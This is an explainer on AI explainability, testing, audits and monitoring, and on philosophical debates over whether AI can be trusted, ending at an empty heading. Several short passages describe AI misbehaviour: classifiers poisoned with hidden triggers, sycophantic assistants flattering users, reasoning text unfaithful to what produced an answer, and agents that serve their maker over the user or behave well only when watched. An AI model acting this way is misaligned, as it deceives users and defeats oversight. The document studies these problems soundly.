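# Explainability, Scrutiny and Trust in AI Systems

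## Why AI systems are hard to understand, and how they are explained and checked

Explainability is the degree to which people can get an understandable account of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works or why it gave a particular output. Research on explainability, known as explainable AI or XAI, grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, as lenders, hospitals, courts and armed forces adopted systems that learn from data and that nobody could follow step by step. Much of the interest comes from the hope that people will trust AI systems, and justifiably so, once someone can explain what the systems do.

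### Opacity

Early AI systems mostly did not have this problem, because programmers wrote their rules and the program could print the chain of rules it had applied. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bacterial blood infections, could show a doctor which rules had led to a diagnosis. But *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) points out that a summary of a system's inner workings is not enough to give its users a good explanation, and that these rule-based systems also worked poorly in the real world.

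Machine learning replaced them. A neural network, now the dominant kind of learning system, consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with an offset b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, and no one chooses their values. They start random. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times.

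Developers know an AI system's architecture (how many units it has and how they connect) and its training method, but not what its parameters do together. The philosopher Sam Baron says in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone, that people put the structure in place, but the system learns on its own how to use it, and inspecting its billions of connections gives no insight. Baron compares this to neuroscience, where researchers also know a good deal about the parts but much less about how information moves through the whole.

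A model can be opaque without being secret. Many companies hide their models from customers and regulators, but even a company's own engineers, who can read every parameter, may be unable to say why the model turned down a particular loan. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. None of them has a label such as "missed a payment", and a concept like that is usually spread over many units, each of which also takes part in other computations. In an ordinary program, by contrast, somebody wrote each line for a purpose and could in principle explain it.

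The practical worry is that a network may reach right answers for the wrong reasons. In a case that became well known in 2017, researchers found that an image-recognition system was identifying horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures. The system did well on pictures from the same collection, but there was no reason to expect it to do well on pictures of horses without the tag, or on pictures that had the tag but no horse.

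### Kinds of explanation

One way to avoid opacity is to use a model simple enough to read. A decision tree for loans might check whether the applicant's income exceeds some threshold, then whether the applicant missed a payment last year, and so on until it reaches a decision, and anyone can trace the path that an application took. Simpler models may be less accurate, however. Gunning and Aha describe a tension in which the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable, with deep neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other, though they call their graph of it "notional" and it plots no measurements. A tree with thousands of branches is also about as hard to read as a network. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman suggests that it may be better not to use deep learning for some high-stakes decisions.

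Post hoc methods explain an opaque model's output afterwards, without changing the model. Two of the most widely used methods score how much each part of the input mattered. One of them, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many slightly altered copies of the case being explained, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. The formula approximates the model near that one case and may be quite wrong elsewhere.

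SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. An input feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant 50 points with no information, 70 with only the income, 40 with only the debts, and 55 with both. Income adds 20 points when it comes first and 15 when it comes second, so its score is 17.5. Debts subtract 10 points when they come first and 15 when they come second, so their score is −12.5. The two scores sum to 5, the difference between 50 and 55. For images, a related technique called a saliency map highlights the regions that most influenced the result, and can draw attention to something like the copyright tag.

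LIME and SHAP describe how a network's outputs vary with its inputs, not the computation inside it. An explanation from either method may therefore be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what produced the output.

The problems of explainability are more pronounced in language models such as ChatGPT, according to *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guide on the OECD's AI policy site. Many of these models write out a chain of reasoning in plain English before they answer, and all of them will give reasons afterwards if a user asks. But this reasoning is itself text from the same opaque network. It may set out the steps that led to the answer, or it may be a plausible story that had little to do with it. Some researchers study the network more directly through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer it and find out which internal patterns stand for which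 concepts, and they have partly succeeded.

In practice, engineers have been the main audience for explanations. Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explainability methods, which included about 30 interviews. Most of the organisations' deployments were for internal use, with engineers running the methods as sanity checks and to catch spurious correlations. The organisations found it much harder to give explanations to the people affected by decisions, partly because of privacy risks and partly because they were unsure what the explanations were for.

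### Kinds of scrutiny

An explanation is one way to find out about a system. Some other ways do not require anyone to understand how the system works. *Scrutiny* here means checking a system, from outside or inside, by any of these ways, whether tests, audits, monitoring or proof.

A test runs the system on cases where the right answer is known and counts the errors. In Baron's example, doctors can measure how often a diagnostic system is right, and whether it stays right for patients in Australia or Europe instead of America, without looking inside it. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), however, people come to trust ordinary software by inspecting its code, understanding its logic or testing it, and all three are difficult with many AI systems. Their code and logic are nearly impossible to inspect or understand, and the systems are too complex or, as with self-driving cars,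 too dangerous to test thoroughly.

An audit is broader than a test. The auditor, preferably someone independent of the developer, examines the data that went into the system, how the developer built it and what it is used for, as well as its results. After release, people or other programs monitor the system in use and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Monitoring matters because the world changes after a model is trained. For example, DARPA was concerned about systems that flag suspicious activity for intelligence analysts. Such a system produces false alarms from the start and may get worse as the patterns in its data drift away from those it learned.

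Formal proof is the most demanding of the four. A mathematician or a proof-checking program shows that the system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a given range, not just for a sample. For instance, a proof might show that no change of brightness below a certain size will alter how a classifier labels a certain image. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the stated property.

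Explanation and scrutiny overlap, because an explanation can help a person find a fault. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek from July 2021, gives an example. An attacker can "poison" an image classifier during training so that it misbehaves whenever a hidden trigger appears in the picture. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an explanation tool that lets a user search for such triggers and test them. As of September 2020, a person with the tool identified poisoned classifiers better than the automated detectors did alone.

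### The claim that explainability produces trust

The public case for explainability very often rests on trust, though explanations have other uses. An engineer who uses a saliency map to debug a classifier may not care whether anybody trusts it. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google PAIR's handbook for designers, calls explaining output to users "critical for building trust". Mitja Kara, writing for the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics, claims that understanding how a system works makes people more likely to trust its decisions. Another rationale is that people have a right to understand decisions about their own lives. Cheon (2025) distinguishes the two rationales and reports that some scholars ground the demand for explanation in human autonomy, while many hold that AI must be explicable to enhance users' trust.

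The claim has had institutional and financial backing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, formulated an explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders (Gunning, 2016), listed the questions that users of an opaque system are left with, including why it did not do something else, when it fails and when they can trust it. The programme aimed to enable users to answer all of them.

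Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. They worked on two kinds of problem. In one, an analyst must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms. In the other, an operator must decide which future missions to give an autonomous vehicle. The evaluation plan described by Gunning and Aha compared people using a system without explanations, with partial explanations and with full ones, and used a standard non-explainable system as a baseline. The measures included users' satisfaction, their understanding of how the system would behave, their performance on the task, and whether their trust was appropriate. About 12,700 people took part in the studies, according to Turek. They preferred systems that provided explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for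 them to need help.

The official aim of DARPA's explainable AI programme, according to its public page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, was for users to "appropriately trust" their machine partners. Users whose trust is appropriate rely on a system where it works and doubt it where it fails, so a good explanation of a bad system should lower their trust. The abstract of the 2021 retrospective omits "appropriately" from its statement of the goal, and Turek's slides list a significant rise in user trust, which came from letting people give advice to a self-driving car, as an achievement in its own right. This may only be shorthand, and Turek reports that the advice also made the car safer. Still, more trust and appropriate trust are different goals, and a programme could achieve one without the other.

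In Europe, the emphasis was on making AI deserve trust. On 8 April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the Commission published. A public consultation on a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. People must be able to oversee the system and make their own informed decisions. The system must work safely and reliably, protect personal data, avoid unfair bias against any group, and benefit society and the environment. The other two requirements are transparency and accountability.

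Explanation comes under the transparency requirement. Developers should explain systems and their decisions in a way suited to the person concerned, and should tell people about a system's capabilities and limits. Scrutiny comes under accountability, which includes auditability. The experts describe auditability as making it possible to assess algorithms, data and design processes. Explainability is thus only part of one of the seven requirements. In July 2020 the group turned the list into a checklist that developers use to assess themselves.

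The Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2024) took effect on 1 September 2024 and applies to most federal agencies. According to the policy, public trust in AI, and in the government's use of it, was low, and this "acts as a handbrake on adoption". Partly to address this, the policy called for agencies' use of AI to be transparent and explainable to the public. A second version followed in December 2025. According to *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, a page from the APS Academy, the civil service's training body, this version still aims to strengthen public trust and requires each agency to publish a statement of how it uses AI and to review that statement at least once a year.

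Baron doubts that explaining how AI is used can be neatly separated from explaining the AI itself, though the first sounds easier. Suppose that Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, tells someone that they owe a large debt, and that officials calculated the figure with a system they do not understand. The officials can say little more than that the AI worked it out, which gives the person no way to challenge the decision. Baron does agree with the government that agencies should probably use AI in many cases, because it does the job better than people do. If so, low trust does harm by slowing the adoption of better systems. But distrust is sometimes justified, and a policy of raising trust makes sense only where the systems deserve more trust than they get.

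Explaining how an algorithm works can reduce trust in it. Newman recounts that in 2020, students in England were outraged and protested in the streets when they learned how a fairly simple algorithm had set their exam grades. It gave weight to their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. The students understood the method well enough, and they lost trust in it as a result. Newman concludes that explainability may be necessary for trust but is unlikely to be sufficient, and that it must be accompanied by testing, independent audits and accountability. If the algorithm was unfair, the explanation worked as it should, because the students had good reason to distrust the method. Conversely, a fluent explanation of a wrong answer might persuade people and leave them worse off than if they had heard no explanation.

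The common claim therefore conflates two questions. The first is whether explanations make people trust AI systems more, which psychologists can test by experiment. The second is whether explanations make people's trust better founded, so that they trust the systems that deserve it and not the rest. Surveys of attitudes cannot settle the second question, because the answer also depends on how good the systems are. It depends too on how trusting a machine differs from merely relying on it, and philosophers disagree about that.

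## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Engineers and philosophers tend to mean different things by trust. According to *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025), the usual assumption in technical fields is that people should trust a system if a technical evaluation shows that it reliably does its job. Many philosophers would call that *reliance*, which means acting on the expectation that something will work, with no assumption about its motives. People rely on seat belts, buses and the habits of strangers. On the usual philosophical view, trust requires something more than reliance. If AI systems cannot meet that further requirement, nobody can trust them in the strict sense, however well they work, and "trustworthy AI" is a confused goal.

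### What trust adds to reliance

The modern debate began with the moral philosopher Annette Baier, whose *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance. Someone who trusts depends on another person's goodwill and can be betrayed. Baier's example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours in Königsberg could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he did not walk for their sake. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), Baier recalled first defining trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and later as entrusting something one values to another's care. Baier added that neither definition was meant to imply a deliberate decision.

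Karen Jones (1996) described trust as optimism about another's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that the other will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. This optimism affects how people interpret evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who concludes that a friend is late "because she has no regard for my feelings" distrusts her. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones wrote that people can rely on machinery, but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". The artificial agents Jones had in mind were probably firms and government bodies, which the same passage mentions, but the wording could also cover a machine with a will.

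Katherine Hawley (2014) thought that trust depends on commitments, not motives. On her account, you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it. You distrust them if you believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges the quantities, and you have come to count on the leftovers. If there are none one day, you may be disappointed, but you have no complaint, since she never committed to feeding you.

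Baier, Jones and Hawley all started from trust between people. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can also trust objects, in a different sense. A climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about whether it will hold. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it shows without checking them. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) describes this kind of trust as a disposition to accept at once that the thing will work and to brush aside doubts about it. Reliance does not require this disposition, because a climber can rely on a rope and still check it every minute. For Nguyen, the purpose of such trust is to let people make other people and things part of their own ability to act. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) goes further and treats trust as a basic stance towards people, objects and one's own senses, which comes before any justified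 belief about them.

Viehoff points out that Nguyen's proposal conflicts with the others in particular cases, although it sounds compatible with them. If Kant's neighbours stopped thinking about whether he would come, they trusted him in Nguyen's sense but only relied on him in Baier's.

### The category mistake argument

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group, called the idea behind its guidelines "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who reject this conclusion, set out the argument for it as follows:

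1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or adheres to moral obligations towards them.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this argument, a swindler is untrustworthy but an AI system is not, because neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to it, just as no colour applies to the number seven.

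*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defends a detailed version of the argument, limited to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. When A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what B does. A self-driving car can meet these conditions. But Ryan holds that B must also be able to betray A, and that A must expect B to act from goodwill or from a commitment to their relationship. People feel disappointed, not betrayed, when a computer will not start or a lift is out of order. In Ryan's view, goodwill requires feeling, and nothing matters to a system that feels nothing, even if it acts as a caring person would. Ryan also holds that a commitment requires someone who can properly be blamed, and that people should blame those who build and use the system, not the system itself.

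Some theorists define trust as only a rational prediction that someone will do what one expects. AI systems can be trusted in that sense, but Ryan replies that the definition describes reliance. In an example Ryan takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour without trusting him. Trust also does not always require a good record, because former enemies sometimes make peace after years of broken agreements.

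The employer example also suggests a reason to care about motives that has little to do with feelings. Knowing why someone behaves well helps people predict what they will do when circumstances change. If the employer stops fearing sanctions, he will probably behave differently, and his staff can't tell that from his record so far.

Betrayal is a less convincing test. Baier wrote that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises most later writers for ignoring the possibility of being let down. In Viehoff's example, a student misses an online meeting that the teacher trusted them to attend. The teacher is slightly annoyed, but "betrayed" would be far too strong. Conversely, a violinist whose bow fails mid-concert feels something worse than disappointment. If people can breach trust without betraying anyone, the fact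 that a lift cannot betray its passengers does not show that they cannot trust it.

Ryan's case against machine goodwill also relies on a dated picture of AI. Ryan writes that artificial agents act on criteria and rules from their design and development, and that any emotional reactions they display are pre-programmed. That describes MYCIN well enough, but no one wrote a neural network's responses. This is not evidence that networks have goodwill, but it means the case against it has to rest on their lack of feeling rather than on the claim that their reactions were programmed.

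Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, instead asks what trust is for. People depend on one another, which makes them vulnerable, and trust reduces that vulnerability because trustworthy people respond to it. A friend keeps a secret partly because you trust them to, but a car is no less likely to break down because its driver is counting on it. Al's summary for general readers, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, gives the example of YouTube's algorithm, which does not recommend better videos to people who trust it. Al concludes that people should trust the developers and users of AI, who can respond to that trust.

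This version allows for trust in some things that are not human. Al thinks that people can trust dogs and hospitals, which respond to trust, whereas Ryan puts a dog that tears up the sofa in the same class as a broken lift. Al also accepts that a hospital that delivers perfect care is not trustworthy if its staff are indifferent to their patients' trust. This is awkward, because many patients would choose that hospital and say that they trusted it. Still, Al's central premise has the advantage that one can check it by finding out whether a system behaves differently when someone counts on it.

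### Trustworthiness without motives

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp deny that trustworthiness requires any particular psychology. They argue that some self-driving cars are more trustworthy than others, and that this would still be true if it turned out that no car has goodwill.

Hawley's account looks easier to extend to machines, because one could treat a system's design as its commitments. Simion and Kelp think this fails too. A cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest, most common tumours would work exactly as designed, and so meet all its "commitments", but it would obviously be less trustworthy than a system that can recognise them.

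On their own account, being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. A system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations to do that task, and the closer it comes to that, the more trustworthy it is. It is trustworthy without qualification if it comes close enough on all the tasks that matter in the context, which also determines how close is enough.

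A machine's obligations come from its functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that does not is malfunctioning, so this kind of obligation does not depend on a promise. Simion and Kelp distinguish two kinds of function. A *design function* is what the designers intended. An *etiological function* is something useful that things of this kind did in the past and that helps explain why they still exist. Knives have both, since people make them to cut and keep making them because they cut. When the two conflict, the etiological function takes precedence. Diagnostic systems exist because they find tumours, so one whose bad design makes it miss them violates an obligation even when it works as its designers planned.

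The account also gives a reason for lists of requirements like the European one. A property belongs on the list for a given kind of system if the system needs it to fulfil its function. Simion and Kelp suggest that credit-scoring systems plausibly ought to be explainable because people need to know why a lender refused them and how to improve their score. A diagnostic system may not need to give patients an explanation that they could not understand.

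Fei Song, one of four philosophers who published comments on Kelp and Simion's work, objected that if AI systems can be trustworthy, people can trust them, and so the systems must be able to betray people, which seems absurd. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, answer that someone can be perfectly trustworthy in a situation where nobody ought to trust them, for instance because a prankster has planted false evidence against them. They are also willing to say that AI can betray us. They argue that disappointment in the lunch example comes from expecting that something will happen, while betrayal comes from expecting it because it *ought* to happen. There are facts about how an AI system ought to work, so the second kind of expectation can be appropriate. They add that trust may not require a risk of betrayal, since people who trust in God do not think that God might betray them.

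The reply about betrayal overlooks the difference between malfunctioning and wronging someone. A heart ought to beat, but it does not owe this to anyone. If my heart stops, it has malfunctioned but has not wronged me, whereas breaking a commitment in Hawley's sense normally wrongs someone. Simion and Kelp have shown that we can hold machines to standards, which goes beyond predicting what they will do, but not that machines can owe anything to their users.

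Dong-yong Choi doubts that having a function creates an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion respond that the obligation holds only when the thing is functioning normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs has not breached any obligation. Carter, in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, and Rune Nyrup raise a harder objection. Carter describes YouTube's recommender as optimised to keep people watching. It might do this very well while spreading conspiracy theories, and Kelp and Simion's account would apparently have to call it trustworthy. They accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone who promptly carries out the murders the boss orders can be a trustworthy gang member. In their view, the moral norms apply to how people use the recommender, not to how trustworthy it is.

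That answer is consistent, but it makes the word "trust" less useful. A viewer who asks whether to trust the recommender wants to know whether it will show them things that are true and worth watching, not whether it is good at holding their attention. The account addresses this question only if the system's function happens to be what the viewer wants from it.

### A separate notion of trust for AI

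Zanotti and colleagues avoid the argument about motives by separating trust in AI from trust between people. They argue that the notion of trustworthy AI is useful only if it covers more than reliability, which already describes how well an algorithm performs. It could include qualities such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's ability to decide for themselves. They argue that the two kinds of trust still have a common core, since both require reliability and something beyond it, and both arise where people are vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome.

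Their main example is software that detects skin cancer from images. Such systems have matched and often outperformed doctors in tests, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. This example is weaker support for their claim than they suggest, because a system that misses cancers on dark skin is simply unreliable for those patients. Their other concerns are better evidence that reliability is not enough. Even a system that is equally accurate for everyone may leave it unclear who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, or how much a treatment plan should depend on its output.

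A sceptic could accept all this and still call such systems "reliable and ethically acceptable" rather than trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues admit that a different word is possible, but they keep "trust" because they think the common core is important enough to justify it.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the whole debate and split trust into reliance and an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Nearly everyone agrees that trust in AI requires reliance on something that works. The disagreement is over the rest, and Durán and Pozzi find four ways of defending trust in AI:

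- Some philosophers credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. Starke and colleagues compare them to the Berlin key, which no one can take out of the lock without locking the door, and which therefore plays a part in making residents lock up.
- Ferrario and colleagues require no agency. For them, trust begins when a user relies on a system without monitoring it any longer.
- Nickel holds that a doctor trusts a system by giving it discretion over some matter and expecting it to work as it should, while the moral obligation to make it work falls on its makers.
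- Sutrop argues that talk of trust in AI is really about trust in the people and institutions behind it.

Durán and Pozzi raise doubts about each. They question how anything with as little agency as a key could be responsible for what it does, and why the end of monitoring should turn reliance into trust when people rely on many things they never monitor. They do not choose among the four, and they recommend dealing thoroughly with reliability before asking whether morally loaded trust in AI is possible.

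### A ladder, a diagnostic system and an agent

On the accounts of Baier, Jones and Hawley, a person can rely on a ladder but not trust it. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, maintains that people sometimes really do trust a ladder to hold their weight, and Nguyen would agree if the person climbs without thinking about the rungs. Zanotti and colleagues imagine an old, rickety ladder with a colleague, Jessie, holding it steady. The ladder can break, and Jessie can get distracted or let go on purpose. But Jessie has a moral obligation not to, which gives the climber some assurance that no ladder can offer. The climber's attitude to Jessie therefore includes something that their attitude to the ladder does not, even if both are called trust.

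The philosophers disagree more about the diagnostic system, but their disagreement makes little practical difference. Ryan and Al would say that doctors only rely on it, while Simion and Kelp would say that it is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to find tumours. Either way, a hospital deciding whether to buy it would need to know how often it is wrong, for which patients, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

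An agent built on a language model, which answers its user's email, books travel and spends money, is a harder case. Ryan's argument depends here on whether the agent feels anything. Its behaviour cannot show this, since Ryan allows that a machine could act as if it cared without caring. Al's argument looks weaker here than it did for YouTube, because a language model's output depends on the text it receives. Telling an agent that its user is counting on it to meet a deadline may therefore change what it does. Al could answer that the agent is reacting to the words and not to the trust, and that a user who trusts it silently gains nothing. But a friend who does not know they are being trusted cannot respond to that trust either.

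The agent can also write "I will send it by Friday". On Hawley's definition, a user trusts the agent if they believe this is a commitment and rely on the agent to meet it. The user may be wrong that it is a commitment. People who break promises can apologise, make amends and lose their reputation, but it is unclear what would count as an agent answering for a broken promise.

It is difficult for Simion and Kelp to say what the agent's function is. Suppose its maker designs it to favour hotels that pay the maker a commission. Simion and Kelp could reply that agents exist because they serve their users, and that this function overrides the design. But if companies keep producing such agents because the commissions are profitable, earning commissions may also be part of the agent's etiological function. The agent could then be trustworthy at earning commissions while serving its user badly.

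Unlike a ladder, an AI agent can fail while working competently, by pursuing something other than what its user wants. The question of motives therefore arises again with agents, even for someone who is sure that they have no feelings. An agent that behaves well only when someone is checking is like Potter's employer, and its record under observation is a poor guide to what it will do unobserved. Users therefore need to know what an agent's good behaviour depends on, even if their attitude towards it is called "reliance".

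### What turns on the choice of words

Viehoff compares accounts that restrict trust to agents with accounts that extend it to objects, using four criteria. A concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate as they do, make sense of how they feel when someone lets them down, and account for distrust. Viehoff finds that neither kind of account is clearly better. Either would do if everyone adopted the same concept and knew what they meant by it. Accounts restricted to agents distinguish depending on a person's response from depending on a mechanism, while accounts that include objects distinguish checking a thing from no longer checking it. Both distinctions are real, and which one the word "trust" should mark is largely a matter of terminology.

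Kelp and Simion argue that philosophers need an account on which AI can be trustworthy, because AI systems already diagnose some cancers better than doctors do, and people who do not trust these systems may refuse to rely on them. This is a good reason to want patients to use accurate systems, but it is not evidence that the systems are trustworthy. Whether patients would refuse to rely on a system they regard as a mere tool is a question for psychologists.

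Ryan and Al have the opposite worry, that people who speak of trusting AI may go on expecting goodwill from it and may blame the system when they should blame a company. That would be harmful, but whether it happens depends on how people think. Viehoff cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who judged AI by standards of trust were no more likely to hold it fully responsible. Viehoff adds that if some people are confused, one remedy is to explain what trust in a machine is, instead of telling them that there is no such thing.

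Refusing to apply the word "trust" to AI systems has its own drawback, because people then cannot distrust a system either and can only decline to rely on it. Often they do not have that choice, because a large company or a government has adopted the system and they more or less have to use it. Viehoff thinks that people are then better off if they can say they distrust the system, with the suspicion and resentment that the word carries, even if a machine is not strictly a fitting target for resentment. Saying so tells the makers that people expect more of the system than that it usually works. Viehoff grants that this is partly an empirical bet, since speaking this way could also make people too ready to believe a company that calls its product trustworthy.

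## Being trustworthy, seeming trustworthy and being trusted

Whatever philosophers conclude about the word "trust", many people see nothing odd in saying that they trust AI. Landes, Claessens and Everett found that participants thought it natural to speak of trusting an AI system, but not of trusting the moon or a number. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI is worth studying even if it rests on a conceptual mistake. But people mean several things by "trust", which makes it difficult to study.

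### Four things that can come apart

Everett and colleagues distinguish four concepts. A system's *actual trustworthiness* is whether it deserves trust for a given task, whether or not anyone notices. Its *perceived trustworthiness* is a person's judgement that it deserves trust. *Trust* is an attitude of willingness to depend on the system when the outcome is uncertain. *Trusting behaviour* is what people do, such as following the system's advice or letting it book a flight.

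In a model that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995 to describe trust within organisations, and that psychologists now apply to AI, these form a chain. The other party's real qualities shape how people perceive it, the perception produces trust, and trust leads to action if the risk seems acceptable. But any two of the four can come apart. Suppose that an app checks photographs of moles for skin cancer:

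| Pair | How they can come apart |
|---|---|
| Actual and perceived trustworthiness | The app misses half the cancers, but its polished design convinces users that it is accurate. |
| Actual trustworthiness and trust | The app is excellent, but someone who had a bad experience with a different app is unwilling to depend on it. |
| Actual trustworthiness and behaviour | The app is poor, but a clinic requires its nurses to follow it. |
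| Perceived trustworthiness and trust | A user believes that the app beats most doctors but cannot bring herself to leave a question about cancer to it. |
| Perceived trustworthiness and behaviour | A user thinks the app is mediocre but follows its advice because the next appointment with a dermatologist is four months away. |
| Trust and behaviour | A user is willing to depend on the app but never opens it, for fear of what it might find. |

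Psychologists have documented several mismatches like these. People quickly lose trust in an algorithm when they see it fail at something that looks easy, although such a system can still do better than people overall. Some people are also readier to trust than others. In England, people's tendency to trust other people correlates at about 0.45 with their tendency to trust automated systems, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Part of a user's trust in an app therefore comes from the user's own disposition.

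Some researchers have nevertheless used one of the four as a measure of another. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies, some with co-authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that treat the rate at which programmers accept an AI tool's suggestions as their trust in the tool. Acceptance also depends on things like time pressure and what is at stake, and many programmers use these assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. Even if acceptance did measure trust, a high rate would not show that the trust was appropriate, because programmers may be accepting insecure code.

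Economists also measure trust through behaviour, using a game in which one player sends money to a second player, who decides how much to send back. Some researchers have put an AI system in the second player's place. But an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, so it is hard to say what temptation the first player is trusting it to resist.

### How people judge a system

Most users cannot measure how well an AI system works, so they infer it from what they can see. People judge strangers in the same way. They form an impression of someone's character after seeing their face for a tenth of a second, and irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead them. Everett and colleagues argue that people extend these habits to machines that behave socially.

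One cue people use to judge an AI system is its fluency. A language model can write smooth sentences whether or not it has the facts right, and Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* that fluent answers may hide uncertainty and unsupported claims. Research by Rathje and colleagues suggests that people see "sycophantic" AI tools, which tell users what they want to hear, as more intelligent and more moral. Users may also go by the maker's name, and one trust questionnaire includes an item on whether they feel assured because a "reputable institution" made the system. A good reputation is at least some evidence of a good product, but smooth prose and flattery are not, because a bad system can produce them as easily as a good one.

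People also judge whether a system is moral, as well as whether it works. Malle and Ullman distinguish *performance trust*, which concerns whether a system is reliable and capable, from *moral trust*, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust does not require the system to have motives, only that people judge it as if it did. The two kinds of trust can diverge. For example, autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. Claessens and Everett compared 20 AI systems and found that performance was the better indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

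*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined these judgements in an experiment with 270 American Reddit users. Each participant installed a browser extension that showed an AI assistant beside a post about updated COVID-19 vaccines. For about half of the participants, chosen at random, the assistant gave only a summary of the post. For the rest, it also gave topic tags and a fact-check. About half of each group also saw a short panel explaining the outputs. The researchers had prepared all the text in advance and checked it for accuracy, so participants assigned the same combination of features saw the same text.

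Participants then rated how intelligent and how humanlike the assistant seemed. They also rated it on the three qualities in the model by Mayer and his co-authors: ability (it is competent), integrity (it is honest and principled) and benevolence (it has the user's interests in mind). On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.4 for ability, 4.8 for integrity and 4.1 for benevolence. Each number in the table is how many standard deviations higher a trust rating tended to be when the rating on the left was one standard deviation higher and the other one stayed the same.

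| | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Person-likeness | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Participants who found the assistant intelligent also thought it more competent, benevolent and honest, with the strongest link for competence. Those who found it person-like thought it more benevolent, but not reliably more competent or honest.

These are correlations between people's answers to the same questionnaire, so they do not show that seeming intelligent causes trust. Part of the link with ability is almost true by definition, because the intelligence scale asked people to rate the assistant from "incompetent" to "competent". In the randomised part of the experiment, showing three functions made the assistant seem more versatile, but neither that nor the explanation panel reliably changed any of the three kinds of trust. Ratings still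 varied a good deal among people who saw an identical assistant, so that variation must have come from differences between the people.

The finding about benevolence would matter if it were causal, because a company can easily give an assistant a name and a warm tone. Users might then believe that the assistant has their interests at heart, even if the company designed it to serve someone else's.

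### What trust questionnaires measure

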